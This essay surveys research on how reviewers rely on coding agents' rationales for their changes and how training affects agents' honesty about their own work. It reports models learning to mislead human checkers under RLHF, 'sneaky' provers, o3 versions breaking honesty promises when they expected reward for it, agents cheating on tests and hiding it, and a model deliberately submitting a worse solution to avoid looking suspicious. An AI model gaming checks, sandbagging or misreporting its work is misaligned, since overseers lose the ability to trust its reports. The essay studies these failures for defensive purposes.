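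The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 raised. They concentrated on the parts of the code its review mentioned, while those who started without a review commented on a much wider range. With GPT-4's help, they reported more minor problems but no more serious ones. They also didn't save time, even with the complete list, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

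*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) cites experiments in which reviewers were less likely to notice bugs in files that appeared further down. Instructions also affect what reviewers find. In an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, asking reviewers to focus on security made them far more likely to find vulnerabilities. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve the results further, even when the checklist fitted the change.

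None of these texts defended the code, so the experiments can't show how a rationale would affect reviewers. They do suggest that people look where a text points them, so even the false Redis rationale could help the reviewer by naming the loader. A rationale that discussed only the validation rules would probably keep the reviewer's attention on those rules.

### How maintainers respond to agents' descriptions

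Maintainers turn down many changes whose descriptions clearly don't match the code. In the sample that Gong and colleagues studied, maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Mismatched pull requests also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

Much of the 52-point gap in acceptance rates between mismatched pull requests and the others comes from GitHub's Copilot. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, maintainers accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the others, a gap of about 20 points. The full gap is therefore not good evidence that maintainers notice false descriptions and stop trusting the code.

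Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished drafts. Most of them described changes that weren't there, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer can reject such a draft without reading it closely. Mismatched pull requests also received fewer comments than the others. If maintainers had been disputing the descriptions, they would probably have commented more. Some association between mismatch and rejection still remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

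These results provide little evidence about the errors that are hardest to find, because the mismatch score can miss a false claim about code outside the diff. Maintainers also accepted 115 of the pull requests with a clear mismatch.

Well-organised descriptions seem to speed up review. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), agents' pull requests with more structured descriptions got quicker responses and decisions, though simpler changes or better code might explain this. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analysed 80,000 pull requests from before coding agents existed. A statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of acceptance and of an engaged reviewer. But the 64 developers they surveyed considered such a statement important less often than the purpose of the change or an explanation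 of the code.

A missing rationale may also be a warning sign. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites research linking commit messages without a rationale to more defects and fewer acceptances, but people wrote most of those messages. A programmer who leaves out the rationale may have been careless with the code too, whereas an agent can easily write a tidy rationale for any change. The link could therefore disappear once every change comes with a rationale.

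Acceptance and speed are also poor measures for the present purpose. A convincing rationale for a faulty change would improve both.

Sometimes nobody reads the rationale. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of examining its code. The pull requests in Gong and colleagues' sample averaged about 0.73 reviews each, so at least a quarter had none. When people take part, they don't seem less engaged than usual. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents attracted more comments.

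### Reasons that predate the change

A reviewer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's account can look for the reasons elsewhere. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons for 63 commits in five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need for it and the alternatives to it were more often in bug reports and pull-request discussions.

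In one commit message for OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, the developers announced that they were dropping support for ALPN, which lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. They didn't explain why in the message. The reason, a fault in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, was in two bug reports and a code comment. One of the reports also listed workarounds the developers had considered.

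Sun and colleagues built a tool, Argus, that uses a language model to collect and summarise such passages. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Twelve programmers who tried the summaries found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. The study didn't measure whether the summaries helped anyone find a bug.

A bug report written before a fix can't have been fitted to it, and neither can the rationales that RETRACE reconstructs. The report can show a reviewer that a change solves the wrong problem. It is less likely to help with an error like the one in Flipt, unless somebody happened to mention that the loader validates only top-level sections.

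### Explanations that make people accept wrong answers

Studies of how people use AI advice have tested the effect of explanations more directly than studies of code review have. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

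Experiments with language models have produced similar results. In a preregistered 2025 experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People again relied more on responses that included explanations, whether or not the responses were correct. They relied less on incorrect responses when these gave sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

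The second result is somewhat reassuring because readers can use a visible flaw in an explanation. But the Redis rationale has no inconsistency for readers to notice, so a source would help them more.

In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked people to check factual claims with the help of ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved by a search system. People who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem, but people who saw both sides didn't do significantly better than those who read the passages.

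These experiments support the advocacy view more strongly than any evidence from code review does. They may apply less well to programmers, who usually know more about their code than a participant knows about a random factual claim, and who can run the program. A professional reviewer may also have more to lose from a mistake. But a reviewer with a long queue of agents' pull requests has a strong incentive to believe a plausible explanation and move on.

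### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People sometimes use explanations to catch an AI's mistakes. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Someone given only the answer to a hard maze has to solve the maze to check it, but someone who also sees the proposed route can check whether it runs through a wall. Showing the route reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, while explanations that took more effort to use helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept wrong advice.

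Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reached a similar conclusion the same year after reviewing research on AI-advised decisions. They argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Many explanations don't make this possible. For example, highlighting the words that led a model to call a review positive doesn't establish that the review is positive.

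An invented example shows how this applies to code. Suppose a missed fault would take up four hours of a maintainer's time, and the maintainer thinks there is a 10% chance of one. A check that is certain to find it would save 24 minutes on average (10% of 240). If working out how Flipt loads its configuration takes 40 minutes, the maintainer will reasonably skip the check. A rationale that gives the file and line where the loader supposedly calls the method might cut the check to five minutes, which would make it worth doing.

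But the rationale may also change the maintainer's estimate of the risk. If its confident tone lowers the estimate from 10% to 1%, the check is worth only 2.4 minutes, so the maintainer will skip it even though it now takes only five. A rationale can therefore make an error easier to find and still make the reviewer less likely to find it. It helps when it reduces the time needed for the check by a larger proportion than it reduces the reviewer's estimate of the risk.

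For a change to a program, the easiest checks to offer a reviewer are usually a command to run, an input with its expected result, or a precise location in the existing code. A claim such as "The loader handles validation automatically" includes none of these, so the reviewer has to work out how the loader behaves, which is most of the work of reviewing the change properly. Such checks don't save the reviewer work in finding overlooked requirements, because that still requires comparing the change with the task.

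The maze results also suggest avoiding explanations that take as much effort to check as the original problem, because they give readers little reason to check them. A long rationale with dozens of true statements about the diff could go unchecked for this reason, especially if the one doubtful claim is near the end.

Favourable framing can sway both human and model reviewers, and some kinds of training make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. To guard against this, a reviewer of an agent's change could read the task and the diff first, write down any questions, and only then read the rationale for claims to test. Conley suggested a similar precaution, hiding other people's comments from reviewers until they had submitted their own, so that each would approach the code independently. Reading the rationale last would be slower than starting with a good description,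 and a reviewer new to the project might struggle to understand the change.

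## How training shapes the agent's account of its work

What developers reward during training partly determines how convincing an agent's rationale is and whether the agent admits to problems. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a set of tests, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If models rationalize because it scores well, developers may be able to change that by scoring rationales differently.

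Models differ widely in how they report their work. Smyth and colleagues found that, among incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, 59% of Claude Opus 5's reports were misleading, compared with 96% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The models differ in many ways besides how their developers rewarded them, so the comparison can't show that rewards caused these differences. It does suggest that the tendency to produce misleading reports isn't equally inherent in all language models.

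### One reward for the work and its defence

Suppose an agent submits a change that contains an error, along with a rationale. A grader reads both and awards one point if it thinks the work is right. Say, hypothetically, that the grader approves 5% of such changes when the agent admits the error and 40% when the agent argues that everything works. Arguing that everything works then gets eight times as much reward on average, so training over many tasks will make such arguments more common. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the error, because a confident rationale will also tend to outscore a hesitant one.

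Grading the change by hidden tests alone removes this incentive, because the agent's account no longer affects its reward, but it also leaves accurate accounts unrewarded. Yang and colleagues note that current rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewarding an answer and its supporting argument together can teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human approval or a substitute for it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A second model, trained to imitate human judgments, gave the answer and argument a single score. After the model was trained, people approved its answers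 more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. People with three minutes to check accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to stop contradicting itself.

The same thing happened with code when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30% before the training, even though they spent slightly longer on them. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students thought of.

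The models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused most of the harm.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Rewarding only correctness can also make work hard to check by making it hard to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to answer primary-school mathematics problems correctly. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

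Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the same prover earned rewards for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
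4. The new solutions went into the verifier's training for the next round.

Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler and harder for people to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the human study may have been flawed.

In both studies, training made a model more convincing, but Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answers, so the helpful prover got no reward for making a wrong solution convincing. To reward persuasive rationales safely, a developer would also need an independent way to tell which changes work.

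The helpful prover, which wrote the checkable solutions, was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest a model could avoid this loss by keeping its working separate from its proof that the answer is right. A coding agent's rationale is already separate from its code, so training the rationale to be checkable might not make the code worse. But checking the Redis rationale requires the loader's source, whereas a mathematics solution contains nearly everything the verifier needs.

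### Learning what the grader likes

Training can also affect how a model reasons about its choices. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that the longer they rewarded a small model for a behaviour, the more it rationalized that behaviour when later instructions forbade it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a more general habit. They wanted to know how far a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because, when the grader rewards good work, a model that aims to please the grader acts just like one that aims to do the task well.

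To change what the model believed, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, using a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

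The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a separate experiment on coding style, the researchers trained another model to cheat on tests, and its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

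These results are strong evidence against a fixed tendency. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. But this honesty may not last once the model thinks nobody is grading for it. The o3 versions were not released products, the trend varied between tasks, and the experiment tested promises, not rationales. Still, a model that adjusts its honesty in this way would probably fit a rationale to whatever it thought its reader would reward.

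Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of a Claude Mythos model. After obtaining the correct answers without permission, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score determines the reward for the confession but never affects the reward for the answer.

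*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself, collect a reward, and keep whatever it gained by cheating. In one example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a program that passes the tests without doing the job. If the only reward is for the task, cheating is the better strategy.

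A model that has cheated decides separately whether to confess. Suppose it can fool the confession judge half the time by denying that it cheated. Confessing then earns more reward on average as long as the judge verifies an honest confession more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect verification to be easy, because the model can point to the exact trick it used, and confirming one admitted fault takes less work than searching for every possible one.

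More generally, honesty pays when the judge accepts true accounts more often than false ones. If the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions, a figure added here for illustration, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Task | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports truthfully | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

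Training with confessions rewards a model more for admitting that it cheated than for denying it, but still rewards cheating more than an honest attempt. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

To test the argument, the researchers chose a judge that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right. In the translated example that OpenAI published, a sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the word counts.

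This result fits the argument well, but the researchers didn't repeat the training without the confession reward. A model that keeps using a trick may get better at recognising it even without the reward, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a percentage of all answers, including the good ones, so the percentage of bad behaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. A later comparison found that training mainly led the model to identify bad behaviour as a failure where its confessions had previously expressed uncertainty. That might reflect more thorough checking as much as greater honesty.

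### Known shortcuts and unnoticed errors

When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This matters a great deal for hidden errors. A confession for the Redis change, constructed here, might include this entry:

> Reject invalid Redis settings: fully complied. RedisCacheConfig has a validate method, and the loader calls it.

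The agent would be honestly reporting what it believed. OpenAI's judge can grade a confession without establishing whether the answer met its objectives, which makes confession training possible on almost any task. But a judge without information about how the loader works could easily accept this entry, and training would then reinforce it. Even if the judge sometimes rejected the entry, the agent couldn't give a true account without first discovering the error.

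Confessions should work much better when the agent knows what it has done. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated by satisfying a test that conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognised the conflict. The agent disclosed the conflict at least partly in 55% but explained it clearly in only 30%. In 34%, it knew about the conflict and didn't disclose it. A reward for honesty could substantially increase disclosure in those cases, since the agent already has the information.

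Several earlier examples belong in the same group. The agent that deleted a test and reported it as converted knew that it hadn't converted it, and the agent that left a flaw in place because the tests wouldn't check for it knew about the flaw. The NodeBB agent is a borderline case because it knew only that it had guessed, but a good confession would list the guess as an uncertainty.

Learning to admit one kind of falsehood can carry over to others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to state false facts and then confess, which made them more likely to reveal hidden goals when questioned in sabotage tests. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) report that the trained model makes more factual mistakes on similar questions. The training also has models confess to lies built into the examples, so it doesn't show that a model can find mistakes it has overlooked.

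Barak and colleagues also mention that a confession follows a fixed structure, so the model may answer everything it is asked honestly and still miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The judge scores whether the list of objectives is complete, but the list will still omit any requirement that both the agent and the judge overlook.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

Training can also encourage a model to look for errors it hasn't noticed, if the grader can find them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and then assess them. Before this training, a model asked to do both at once tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

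The verifier, a model trained on proofs that experts had scored, gives each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The author predicts that score and lists any flaws. If both parts follow the required format, then

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's predicted score is to the verifier's and on whether the flaws it lists are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it instead correctly identifies the flaws, it can get 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting its flaws.

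Under this reward, a model that fails to report a flaw loses the 0.24 whether it missed the flaw or lied about it, which encourages careful checking. After training, when the model couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. When it used its own scores to pick the best of 32 attempts, the chosen proofs were clearly better than average, though the verifier that judged them had also helped train the model.

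Without a check on whether the flaws were real, the verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score and inventing flaws to justify it, much like the models that rejected correct code with vague complaints. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check the listed flaws, and its average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Developers could try something similar with code by using hidden tests to score the agent's prediction that its change works. But a failed test shows only that something is wrong, so they would still have to check whether the agent had named the real fault. Tests also miss some faults, so training would reward the agent for calling some faulty changes correct.

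### Whether the author should write the account

OpenAI's model writes its confession in the same conversation as its answer. Barak and colleagues think this may help, because the model can draw on its earlier internal activity, including reasoning it never put into words. They don't know how much it helps, and want to test whether models report more accurately on their own work than on another model's.

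However, the same arrangement risks the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches. Leniency is mainly a problem for the confession's list of objectives, which requires verdicts, while the author's memory is most useful for the list of uncertainties. A developer could therefore ask the author only for the uncertainties and have a fresh copy give the verdicts.

Training may also reduce the leniency. Shao and colleagues' model learned to recognise many of its own failures even though it assessed each proof immediately after writing it. The researchers didn't compare these assessments with ones made in a fresh context, so some leniency may remain.

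Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with reasoning traces by giving a monitoring model one or the other and testing, among other things, whether it could detect that a hint had influenced an answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession, though in some tests the confession helped. The researchers regard confessions and traces as complementary. OpenAI found that confessions work even when the model answers without writing a trace.
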